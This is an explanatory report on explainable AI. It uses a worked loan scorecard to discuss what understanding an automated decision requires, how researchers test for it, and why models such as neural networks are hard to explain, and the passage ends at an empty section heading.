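# Explaining automated decisions: what human understanding requires, why it is hard to reach, and what it costs in performance

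## What is an automated decision, and who needs to understand it?

An automated decision is one that software makes, wholly or in decisive part, about a person or a situation. Lenders use such software to grant or refuse credit, hospitals to rank patients, and carmakers to steer vehicles. Companies have also begun to give whole tasks to agents built on language models, which take actions on a computer as well as write text. A decision is still automated if a clerk signs the letter but simply follows the number the software gives. The research field that tries to make such decisions understandable to people is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI.

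Consumer lending is a simple example. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 50 points, adds or subtracts points for three facts, and approves the loan if the total is 50 or more. One applicant has an income of 34,000, debts of 12,000 and one late payment in the past year.

| Scorecard | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 50 | 50 |
| Income above 30,000 | +20 | +20 |
| Debt above 10,000 | −25 | −25 |
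| Late payment in the past year | −20 | −20 |
| Total (approval needs 50 or more) | | 25: refused |

Anyone who can add can check this result. Three yes-or-no facts allow only eight kinds of applicant, so a patient reader can also score them all. Nobody with debt above 10,000 gets a loan, because even a high earner who always pays on time ends at 45. The whole scorecard can be stated in one sentence: the lender approves people who owe 10,000 or less and who either earn more than 30,000 or had no late payment in the past year.

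The rule that turns an applicant's details into a score is the *model*, and each detail that goes into it is a *feature*. The points in the table are invented. A real lender gets them from data, through a process called *training*, which the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes for the scorecards of its day. The model builder takes a sample of borrowers, notes what their credit records held at the start, and looks at who had fallen behind or defaulted some 18 to 24 months later. The usual way to connect the two is logistic regression, a formula in which the logarithm of the odds of repayment is a weighted sum of the features:

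log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability that the borrower repays, each x is 1 if the borrower falls in a given range (such as debt above 10,000) and 0 if not, and training finds the weights b that best fit what past borrowers did. Rescaling and rounding these weights produces a scorecard. A credit record can yield hundreds of features, but a typical scorecard keeps eight to fifteen, partly because the features overlap. A feature that predicts default well by itself may get a small weight when others carry the same information, so "minus 25 for debt" describes the model and doesn't measure how debt affects people's finances.

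Now replace the scorecard with something larger. A decision tree is a series of if-then questions, and a small one is about as easy to follow as the table above. But a lender can also train thousands of trees and add up their outputs, or train a neural network, in which numbers pass through layer after layer of weighted sums. The largest language models are neural networks with many billions of weights. Every step of the arithmetic is still there, and a computer could print it all out, but no person could follow it. Raw weights are meaningless to a reader even in very basic networks, as Maxwell and Dumas note in CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023). (CERRE is the Centre on Regulation in Europe, whose members are regulators, companies and universities.)

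A model is *interpretable* if its form is simple enough for people to follow how it reaches its outputs, and *opaque*, or a *black box*, if they cannot follow this. Complexity is the most discussed cause of opacity, but secrecy has the same effect. Even the small scorecard is a black box to the applicant if the lender keeps the points secret. The Federal Reserve said in 2007 that the public knew little about individual lenders' proprietary models.

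People commonly explain an opaque model's output with a *post hoc explanation*, an account that a separate method, or the system itself, gives after the fact. For example, a method might vary the applicant's debt and income, record how the score changes, and report which feature changed it most. The explanation can be wrong about the model's computation. Reading the scorecard avoids this risk because the scorecard is the computation itself.

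Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A *local* explanation covers one output, such as "you lost 25 points for your debt and 20 for your late payment". A *global* explanation covers the whole model, like the one-sentence summary of the scorecard above. Neither can replace the other. A lender that publishes its model's features and their average importance still hasn't told this applicant which of them led to the rejection.

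### Four words that authors use differently

*Transparency* is the availability of information about a system's existence, data, workings and results. A model has *interpretability* if its form is simple enough for people to follow. *Explainability* is the degree to which someone can give the reasons for a system's outputs in a form that the audience understands. *Understanding*, unlike the other three, belongs to a person. People have it if they can use an explanation to predict, question, correct or contest decisions, so in principle one can test for it.

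In practice, one of these can be present without another. If a lender publishes its model's billion weights, it is being transparent about a model that nobody can interpret. A lender that keeps its scorecard secret is not transparent, even though the scorecard is interpretable. A lender may also send a refused applicant a complete and accurate explanation that the applicant does not understand because it uses unfamiliar terms.

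CERRE also discusses that last case, but calls it a failure of "interpretability"; the terms are used inconsistently. CERRE reports two competing conventions. Some scholars reserve "interpretable" for models that people can understand as they stand and "explainable" for black boxes with a post hoc method attached. Others, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use "explainability" for an account of how a system operates and "interpretability" for what its output means. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, treat the two as distinct concepts, but also cite a definition that makes interpretability one component of explainability. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) treats explainability as a property of a system and XAI as a set of methods. It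 also notes that the European Union's AI Act uses "transparency" broadly, to cover both technical documentation and the information an organisation needs to interpret a system's output and use it properly.

So it helps to check what an author means by "explainable" before comparing claims. Someone who calls for "explainable credit models" may want lenders to use scorecards, or to add a better post hoc method to a neural network, and these are very different requests.

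### Four audiences

CERRE reviewed European legislation and case law and found that the required explanations were for four groups: the people affected by a decision; the operators who act on the output; the regulators, judges and auditors who check it; and the data scientists who build the system.

The *person affected* has the most at stake and usually the least information. An American case from before the spread of machine learning shows what is missing when the reasons are vague. In 1980 Terry Fischl, a 27-year-old with two sales jobs, applied for 12,000 dollars of credit to buy a BMW. General Motors' finance company turned him down with a form letter whose stated reason was that "credit references are insufficient". The real grounds were that his credit history was short and that he had never kept up monthly payments of the size the car would need. Meanwhile the credit report on him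 contained errors: it listed one of his current jobs as a past one, and an account in good standing at Sears as a mere inquiry. The letter gave him no hint of any of this. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), found the stated reason misleading, or at best excessively vague, because Fischl could use it neither to improve his application, nor to correct misinformation, nor to guard against discrimination. (A bank had by then lent him the same sum at a lower rate.)

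A human supervisor made that decision without a scoring system, but a person who faces a score can use a reason in the same ways. The applicant with 25 points needs to know that debt and the late payment counted, and what the file records about each, since either entry may be wrong. It would also help to know that a clean payment record alone would not have been enough (45 points), but 2,000 less debt would have been (50 points). *Information That Matters* (2024) collects questions from people who know little about AI and might be subject to such decisions, on the premise that current explanations rarely meet their needs. It also considers how much they need to know about the intention behind a system, which a list of points doesn't include.

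An *operator* must act on the output, often quickly. CERRE gives the example of a bank officer who must understand why a system has classed a customer as a high money-laundering risk before reporting that customer to the police. The officer has to decide whether to act on this particular alert, and too much information makes the explanation less useful. Someone who supervises a running system and can stop it needs even less information, only enough to tell whether the system is working properly. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, list the questions an operator should be able to answer: why the system did this and not something else, when it succeeds and when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Most of these questions are about more than a single case. For example, a loan officer who knows only why one applicant scored 25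 doesn't know which applicants the scorecard tends to get wrong.

An *auditor or regulator* mostly wants global explanations and documents that stand up to scrutiny. CERRE compares the technical documentation of a high-risk system to the leaflet in a medicine box, which lists dosages, contraindications and side effects. About the loan scorecard, an auditor would ask who chose the threshold of 10,000, whether the lender knows that it amounts to an absolute bar, how refusals are distributed across groups of applicants, and whether the reasons in the letters match the points in the file. Answering the last question also requires many local explanations.

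The *developer* wants to find out what the model has learned and repair it. Developers have time and training that the others lack, and the field developed around them. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), an interview study of organisations, found that the users of local explanations were overwhelmingly machine-learning engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release. The explanations seldom reached end users or the people affected. CERRE still saw the same emphasis in the research of 2023. This matters when judging the methods, because a chart that helps an engineer spot a faulty feature may not help someone who has received a refusal letter.

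Other papers group people differently. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* uses five classes and separates users from deployers, the organisations that put a system into service. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) lists developers, theorists, ethicists and users, and counts both the person who runs an insurance tool and the customer whose price it sets as users. That seems a mistake for this report's purposes, since the two want different things. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) objects that all such lists are coarse, and points to work that focuses instead on what a person already knows and is trying to do. For example, a refused applicant who is a statistician can use an explanation that most other refused applicants would not understand.

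The needs also conflict. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that the formality and accountability regulators and auditors require may clash with the simplicity end users want. CERRE considers a trade-off between ease of understanding and completeness unavoidable, and adds that detailed disclosure can help attackers and reveal trade secrets. Even with the toy scorecard, an applicant who knows the exact threshold can meet it by temporarily moving 2,000 of debt to a relative on the day of the application.

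### Where the demand came from

People wanted explanations for automated decisions long before today's models existed. Credit scoring began in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s, according to the Federal Reserve, most of the largest American banks, finance companies and card issuers used it. In 1976 the US Congress, in the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, gave refused applicants a right to a statement of specific reasons. The main purpose was to deter discrimination, on the theory that creditors who must explain their decisions will discriminate less. Around the same time, researchers on medical expert systems became interested in explanation for a different reason. Their program MYCIN advised doctors on infections by chaining together hand-written if-then rules, and Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation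 Systems*, argued that experts and laypeople alike would be more likely to accept such a program if it could explain its actions. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) wrote that the explanations in this early work consisted mainly of citing the rules behind a particular decision. Because the program was made of these rules, citing them described its reasoning accurately, more or less by construction. But Gunning and Aha later concluded that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation.

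Later systems used learned models, which lack even a list of rules. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues, but says it became popular only when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted it. DARPA planned its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The agency wanted systems that could give users their rationale, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future. The programme started from an apparent tension between accuracy and explainability, which other researchers dispute. Eleven teams worked on models and interfaces, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, since DARPA held that only experiments with people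 could show whether an explanation worked. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), a paper from one of the teams, reported that explanations had to fit their scenario very closely, and that test subjects formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how the AI systems worked, which were often hard to dislodge.

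## What counts as understanding a decision?

If understanding consists of what a person can do with an explanation, researchers can test it one ability at a time. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, recommend defining understanding through abilities because the concept is otherwise elusive. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that people who design explanations without first settling what it means to understand a model or a decision have no well-defined goal. Defining understanding through abilities gives them one, because an examiner can set a question and mark the answer.

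Here is such an exam for the loan scorecard and the applicant who scored 25. The scorecard starts at 50, adds 20 for income above 30,000, and subtracts 25 for debt above 10,000 and 20 for a late payment. The approval threshold is 50. The applicant's file shows an income of 34,000, debts of 12,000 and one late payment. In the last two questions, her file is wrong because she has already repaid 3,000 of the debt and the late payment was someone else's.

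| Ability | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a new case | Would the lender approve someone who earns 28,000, owes 6,000 and paid late once? | No: 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Say what would alter the result | Which single change to the recorded facts would have got this applicant the loan? | Debt of 10,000 or less: 50 points |
| Spot an error | Which entries in her file are wrong? | The debt and the late payment |
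| Contest the result | If she can dispute only one entry, which should it be? | The debt: correcting it gives 50 points, correcting the late payment only 45 |

A person can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the lender tells the applicant only that she would have got the loan with debt of 10,000 or less. She can answer the question about her own case, but she would probably expect the lender to approve the person who owes 6,000, and she would be wrong. A clerk with the scorecard gets every prediction right but cannot tell that the recorded debt is out of date, because the arithmetic doesn't show it. The applicant can notice this without knowing any point values, but she may still waste her appeal on the late payment, perhaps because it is easier to disprove.

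The model itself can also be wrong, and spotting such errors takes knowledge of the world. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk. Someone could reproduce the model's output perfectly without noticing this problem.

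Lipton wrote that people can contest a decision only if its explanation rests on claims that could be shown to be false, and if there is a way to change the decision when they are. "Your debt was 12,000 on 3 March" meets the first condition, but "insufficient credit references" hardly does. Lipton added that little published work on interpretability addressed contesting.

### Lipton's three properties

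Whether anyone can pass these tests depends partly on the model. Lipton distinguished three properties that researchers had been conflating under the word "interpretable".

*Simulatability* concerns the whole model and requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that people can only disagree about it by a few orders of magnitude. A decision tree with thousands of branches may need only a dozen or so questions to classify one applicant, so a person could work out any single decision without grasping the whole tree.

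*Decomposability* means that each part of the model, whether an input, parameter or calculation, has an intuitive explanation. A weight of minus 20 for a late payment qualifies, but a weight on an anonymous or heavily processed feature does not. Even an intuitive weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

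*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, but deep neural networks have no comparable guarantee. Such a guarantee is useful to a developer who has to retrain the model but does very little for the applicant.

Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A linear model with thousands of features is not simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very deep tree. He notes that human decision-makers have none of the three properties. Researchers still use this scheme, though not always with his definitions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts its models by the three properties and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. But it defines algorithmic transparency as being able to see how a model calculates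 its output from its input, whereas Lipton applied the term to the training algorithm.

People may also be unable to simulate a model that seems simulatable in principle. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) therefore used a quiz to measure simulatability and decomposability. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and, for decomposability, about how the formula behaves when one variable moves within an interval. There was no standard protocol for measuring either property. Showing people more of a model's workings also doesn't always help. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an experiment on house prices in which people reproduced a model's predictions more accurately when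 they saw less of its workings, perhaps because seeing all of them was overwhelming.

### Whom to test, and on what task

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that the field's standard for interpretability was "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation.

- *Application-grounded* evaluation uses real people and real tasks. For lending, loan officers would decide on applications with and without explanations, and the researcher would count how many errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim want a further comparison, with explanations that a human colleague writes.
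- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks. Laypeople might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output (*forward simulation*), or say what must change to get a different output (*counterfactual simulation*).
- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people. The researcher measures a stand-in, such as the number of questions in a decision tree.

The last kind requires the fewest resources, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the type of model. Otherwise a researcher can keep shortening decision trees without knowing whether anyone understands them better. In 2017, researchers did not yet know which stand-ins fit which real tasks.

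The term "counterfactual simulation" has more than one definition. In one that Phillips and colleagues report, the examiner specifies the change and asks for the new output. Answering "What if the applicant had no late payment?" takes one addition, while answering "What would have got her the loan?" requires searching through possible changes. The second question is harder and closer to what the applicant wants to know.

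Doshi-Velez and Kim also argue that some systems, such as software that sorts letters by postcode, need no explanation. They trace the need for one to *incompleteness*, meaning that people cannot write down everything they want from the system. A lender can train a model to predict defaults, but the lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode fully, so someone has to look at the model's reasons. Uncertainty alone does not create this need, because people can often quantify it and reason about it formally.

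The easiest test with human participants is to ask them whether they understand. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, cites an earlier review which found that questionnaires in user studies mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. A participant can rate all of these highly without being able to predict any of the system's outputs.

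Psychologists have reason to distrust people's ratings of their own understanding. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The ratings fell after participants wrote out, step by step, how some of these devices work. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*, and found it much weaker for knowledge of facts, procedures and stories. They studied devices, so we can't tell from their results how large the effect is for refusal letters. Still, as a simple precaution, researchers who study explanations could ask participants to explain or predict something before they rate their own understanding.

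### What people ask for, and what a short answer leaves out

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He criticized AI researchers for relying on their own intuitions about good explanations, because experts in a model are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson.

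According to Miller, explanations are *contrastive*. People want to know why one thing happened instead of another, which he calls the foil. Suppose our applicant's sister also earns 34,000 and paid late once, but owes 8,000 and got her loan with exactly 50 points. If the applicant asks why the lender refused her and not her sister, the answer is the debt alone, because both sisters paid late once. If she compares herself with a colleague who earns the same, owes 5,000 and always pays on time, the answer includes the late payment too. *Explainable AI* (2017) treats this as an opportunity, because the explainer needs to give only the difference between the two cases. But people often don't mention their foil, so the explainer has to guess it.

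Explanations are also *selected*. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes, and cognitive biases influence the choice. People also prefer causes to probabilities. Miller reports that a statistical generalisation is unsatisfying without a causal explanation of that generalisation. "Eighteen per cent of borrowers like you default" would therefore be a poor reason to put in a letter. The lender can truthfully write that debt above 10,000 caused the refusal, but the points do not justify adding that debt causes people to default.

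Finally, explanations are *social*, meaning that the explainer fits them to what he thinks the listener already believes. An applicant who knows about her debt but not about the late payment needs to hear about the payment.

All this evidence concerns people explaining things to other people. Miller extends it to software by analogy, arguing that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect the same kind of explanation from them. That is plausible for an applicant reading a decision letter, but less so for an auditor, who wants the causes that a conversational answer leaves out.

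Omissions can hurt the applicant as well. Suppose her letter gives only one reason, debt above 10,000. Six months later she has reduced her debt to 9,000 but moved to a job that pays 29,000. She applies again and gets 30 points, because the late payment still counts and she no longer gets the 20 points for income. The letter was accurate and explained the first rejection well, but it didn't tell her enough to predict the next decision.

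### NIST's four principles

In the final version of its report, published in September 2021, NIST asks for explanations that are both understandable and accurate. The report's four principles apply to any system meant to be explainable.

| Principle | Requirement | For the loan scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes | The refusal letter lists the points |
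| Meaningful | The intended recipients can understand the explanation | The applicant can say what would have changed the result |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process | The points in the letter match those in the file |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only under conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output | The lender doesn't use a scorecard for consumer loans on a business loan |

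NIST changed the wording after the August 2020 draft. According to a summary by the law firm Hunton (2020), the draft said systems should give reasons for "all outputs". The final text drops "all" and also allows reasons for processes. NIST became stricter about knowledge limits. The draft allowed a system to operate under its intended conditions *or* with sufficient confidence, but the final version requires both. NIST gives the example of a bird species classifier that receives a picture of an apple. Read literally, the draft would have let the classifier name a species if it was confident.

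Explanation accuracy is different from the accuracy of the decision. A lender may refuse someone who would have repaid every instalment, and its letter may still correctly list the points that led to the refusal. Most researchers call explanation accuracy faithfulness, and how to test for it is a separate subject. Phillips and colleagues found little work on testing for knowledge limits.

Phillips and colleagues also accept that the "meaningful" and "explanation accuracy" principles are in tension. The US weather service's alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" gives almost no detail about why there is a warning, which suits people who need to reach a shelter. A developer debugging a system needs much more detail. Human experts struggle with this too. Phillips and colleagues cite research on juries which found that most types of explanation from forensic scientists are misleading or prone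 to confusion.

### Can a partly false account give understanding?

A short explanation may be wrong in some cases as well as incomplete. The rule "the lender approves people who owe 10,000 or less" gives the right answer for seven of the eight kinds of applicant. It wrongly predicts approval for people with low debt, an income of 30,000 or less and a late payment, who end at 30 points. Does someone who has learned this rule understand the scorecard?

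The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known objection to explanations of this kind. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, quotes her claim that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". Rudin concluded from this that people should stop using such models in high-stakes cases. Her reasoning is that if an explanation matched the model on every input, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. So an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input.

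Sullivan replies that science has never required strict truth. Scientists use *idealisations*, which are deliberate distortions. For example, physicists explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as points that exert no forces on each other. This is false, but students still learn something real about gases from it. On this view, the task is to separate useful idealisations from deceptive explanations. Some philosophers go further and hold that an explanation can give adequate understanding of a model without matching it perfectly or calculating in a similar way. Others answer that only the true parts of an idealisation contribute to understanding, and the false parts are merely convenient.

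The debt rule fits that last description rather well. High debt does always lead to refusal, and this part of the rule provides most of its usefulness. The other part, that low debt always leads to approval, is false, but it keeps the rule short by leaving out income and late payments.

The comparison with physics is also imperfect, because a physicist's idealisation describes the world, while the debt rule describes another model. Sullivan had argued in earlier work that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a machine-learning model is a lack of evidence linking the model to the world, more than the model's complexity. So there are two links to check, one between the debt rule and the scorecard and one between the scorecard and actual repayment. The rule may summarise the scorecard well even if the scorecard predicts repayment poorly.

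Rudin seems right that a simpler account is wrong somewhere, but the errors may not matter to a given person. The false half of the rule doesn't affect our applicant, who owes 12,000, but it gives a man with low earnings, little debt and one late payment a wrong answer about his own loan. The scorecard has only eight cases, so anyone can check them all and attach a warning for the one that fails. When an opaque model takes hundreds of features, nobody can list the cases where a summary is wrong, which makes Rudin's objection much stronger for the models that most need a summary.

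### What is an explanation worth to a decision-maker?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, think the field should stop pursuing understanding for its own sake. They value an explanation by how much it improves a decision. Their framework needs a *state* s that is unknown at the time (will this person repay?), a set of *actions* a (grant or refuse), and a *utility* u(a, s) that scores each action in each state. An ideal reasoner who knows all the statistical relationships, and who sees some information V before acting, can expect to score

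R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ]

In words: for each piece of information, take the action with the best expected result, then average over all the information that might turn up. With no information, the reasoner has to choose one action for every case, which gives R(∅) = max_a E( u(a, s) ). If X stands for the features of the case, the *theoretic value of explanation* is

Δ = R(X) − R(∅)

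This formula does not include the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who has the features and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Such an explanation can help only people who don't use all the information in the features on their own. Δ is therefore the largest gain that a perfect explanation could provide.

Two further quantities use real people's decisions. The *human-complementary value*, R(X) − R(H), is the value left to gain after the ideal reasoner has made the best use of people's unaided decisions, H. The *behavioural value* is the measured difference between people's average scores with and without the explanation.

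Suppose 70 of 100 borrowers would repay, and each correct decision scores 1. Approving everyone gets 70 right, so R(∅) is 0.70. If perfect use of the files would get 85 right, Δ is 0.15. If loan officers already get 80 right, and nobody could do better from their decisions alone, only 0.05 is left to gain. If they get 81 right once they see explanations, the behavioural value is 0.01, which is a fifth of the gain still available, though small compared with the full 0.15.

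Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the other, they judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. The table gives the change in the share of correct answers for the main types of explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Important words highlighted | +0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
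| Deceptive hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Random words highlighted | +0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |
| Sentiment, books | Words behind the likelier label | +0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) |
| Sentiment, books | Words behind both labels | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) |
| Sentiment, beer | Words behind the likelier label | −0.01 (−0.02 to 0.00) |
| Sentiment, beer | Words behind both labels | −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01) |

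Expert-written explanations for the sentiment task made no difference either. The framework gives a possible reason for the contrast. People are bad at spotting fake reviews. Their unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, and the highlighted words and similar reviews could supply roughly 26 to 39 per cent of the rest. In the sentiment task, nearly all the explanations added almost nothing to the information already in participants' own decisions. Guo and colleagues say the calculation would have predicted this disappointing result before anyone ran the study. That claim is useful to researchers planning such experiments, but it rests on two tasks and on hindsight. For the hotel reviews, they also had to regenerate the explanations because the original data did not include them.

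The random highlighting deserves more attention than they give it, because it raised accuracy by 7 points even though words picked at random carry no information about the model's reasons. The interval for this gain overlaps with the one for real highlighting. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. Whatever the cause, participants can decide better after an explanation without understanding anything about the model, so the framework cannot replace the tests of prediction and error-spotting.

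The framework also fits some audiences better than others. The proof that explanations add nothing for an ideal reasoner applies to a loan officer who has the file open. A refused applicant has never seen the file, so "one late payment in the past year" may be new information to her. One can adapt the framework by counting as X only what she has seen. It is harder to adapt to disputes about the rule itself, because it requires a true state that someone can eventually check. One can check whether a borrower repaid, but not whether it is fair to refuse everyone who owes more than 10,000.

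## Why are automated decisions hard to explain?

The loan scorecard is easy to explain because the lender can publish it, anyone who can add can read it, and it is short enough to keep in mind. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) describes three sources of opacity, each of which removes one of these advantages. Institutions keep their systems secret, most people lack the technical training to read a system even when they can see it, and machine learning optimises over so many dimensions that the result doesn't match the way people reason. Publishing a model ends the secrecy, and training or a hired expert can make up for missing skills, but neither removes the mismatch with human reasoning.

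### Secrecy and missing expertise

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) adapts Burrell's scheme and divides secrecy into two kinds. People may not know that a system exists, or they may know that it exists but not how it works. Many consumer scores are of the first kind, because the companies that calculate them sell them to other businesses. An applicant cannot ask about a score she has never heard of. Telling her that the score exists requires no technical advance and reveals nothing about the formula.

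Revealing how a system works can hurt a company by giving away trade secrets, though courts and legislators have to decide when companies may protect these. It can also help applicants game the rules. Selbst and Barocas point out that some apparent gaming is harmless, because people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a model may also change the thing it predicts. An applicant who gets under a debt threshold by repaying 2,000, rather than by moving the debt to a relative for a day, may have become a safer borrower. Secrecy has little to do with machine learning, since a loan officer can keep his reasons to himself too.

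The usual proposal for ending secrecy is to publish the source code, but reading code takes training, and even trained readers may learn little from it. For a neural network, the code mostly specifies how to multiply and add, and it could be nearly the same for a lending model and a model that recognises cats, because the difference is in the weights. A few trained people are enough if an auditor or a consumer organisation can read the system for applicants, as long as it contains something a trained person can understand.

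### More combinations than a person can follow

Suppose a lender's model uses 20 yes-or-no features. The features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and their answers can combine in 1,048,576 ways. Someone who checked one combination per second without stopping would need about twelve days. With 30 features, it would take about 34 years.

A model can have many possible inputs and still be easy to understand. A scorecard with 20 yes-or-no features can describe over a million different applicants, but a reader needs only 20 weights and a starting value to understand it, because each feature has the same effect for everyone. A late payment, for example, always lowers the score by 20 points. In a large set of trees or a neural network, features can interact. A late payment might lower the score by 20 points in general, by 40 if the applicant has recently moved, and not at all if she has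 also had the same job for ten years. Its effect could be different for each of the 524,288 combinations of the other 19 features.

A learned model may use any of these interactions. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors of prediction, and unless the builder adds a penalty for complexity, a rule that nobody can read is as good as a simple one with the same error. (Often many different models would predict about equally well.) Selbst and Barocas call a model *inscrutable* if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot inspect them in practice. They list four properties that affect this:

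- In a *linear* model, the same change in a feature always changes the output by the same amount.
- In a *monotonic* model, raising a feature always moves the output in the same direction.
- In a *continuous* model, a small change in a feature never causes a sudden jump.
- The *dimensionality* of a model is the number of features it considers.

Well before they had neural networks, lenders used scorecards that broke the first three rules. Selbst and Barocas quote a real one that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described shortly after Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points. The score fell to 30 between six months and about a year and a half, then to 27 until about three and a half years, and did not get back to 39 before seven and a half years. A letter that gave only "length of residence" as the reason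 would suggest that the applicant should stay put, but for several years this would have left her with a lower score than she had on the day she moved in.

Letting people experiment with a model can also mislead them. Credit Karma offered a simulator that showed users how changes, such as taking a new loan, would affect their credit score. Selbst and Barocas think such tools can give people a feel for a simple model. With a complex model, people will probably settle on the simplest rule that fits the few changes they tried and assume that each feature has a steady effect of its own, so they may be satisfied with a wrong understanding of the model.

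Disclosing the model doesn't remove this cause of opacity, because even an expert can't keep half a million exceptions in mind. Researchers can offer summaries that leave something out, or training methods that limit which interactions a model may use. At least in lending, the opacity is also partly a choice, since the lender can use a smaller model. In 2018, Selbst and Barocas wrote that modern credit systems seemed to avoid such complexity, probably because American law required lenders to give reasons.

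### Units that take part in several concepts

Neural networks are also hard to explain because their intermediate results have no names, whereas every number in the scorecard belongs to a stated fact about the applicant. A network's layers consist of *units*, each of which computes a weighted sum, applies a simple function to it and passes the result on. A concept such as "unstable work" or "debt trouble" usually corresponds to a pattern across many units rather than to a single unit, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts. This is called a *distributed representation*.

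Here is an invented example with three units and three concepts. Each number is how much a concept adds to a unit's activity.

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt trouble | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unstable work | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recent move | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If unit 2 is active, that alone doesn't show whether the applicant has debt trouble, unstable work or both. An applicant with both produces activities of 1, 2 and 1 in units 1, 2 and 3. A reader who has the table can recover debt trouble by adding the activities of units 1 and 2, subtracting that of unit 3 and halving the result, which gives 1. But training produces only the weights, not the table. Switching off unit 2 to find out what it does would disturb both concepts at once.

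A network can also represent more concepts than it has units. Four units form six pairs, so they can represent six concepts if each concept activates one pair. This works well when only one concept is present. When two are present, however, concepts that activate pairs 1–2 and 3–4 together activate all four units, and so do concepts that activate pairs 1–3 and 2–4, so the units' activity doesn't distinguish the two combinations. The network can still predict well if such combinations are rare in the data, but a person trying to interpret one unit's activity has to know which other units are active.

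Some of the patterns a model learns may not match any human concept. Selbst and Barocas mention image classifiers that develop features with no equivalent in human thinking. They consider this less of a problem for credit, where experts usually choose the features, such as length of employment. Their point would apply less to a lender that used a neural network on raw bank transactions or the text of an application.

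People cannot read the missing table off a network's weights, even if every weight is published and however much training they have. Researchers may be able to recover part of the table by searching the network's activity for combinations that behave like single concepts, but they then have to name each combination and test whether the network uses it as the name suggests.

### Knowing the rule, the code and the run

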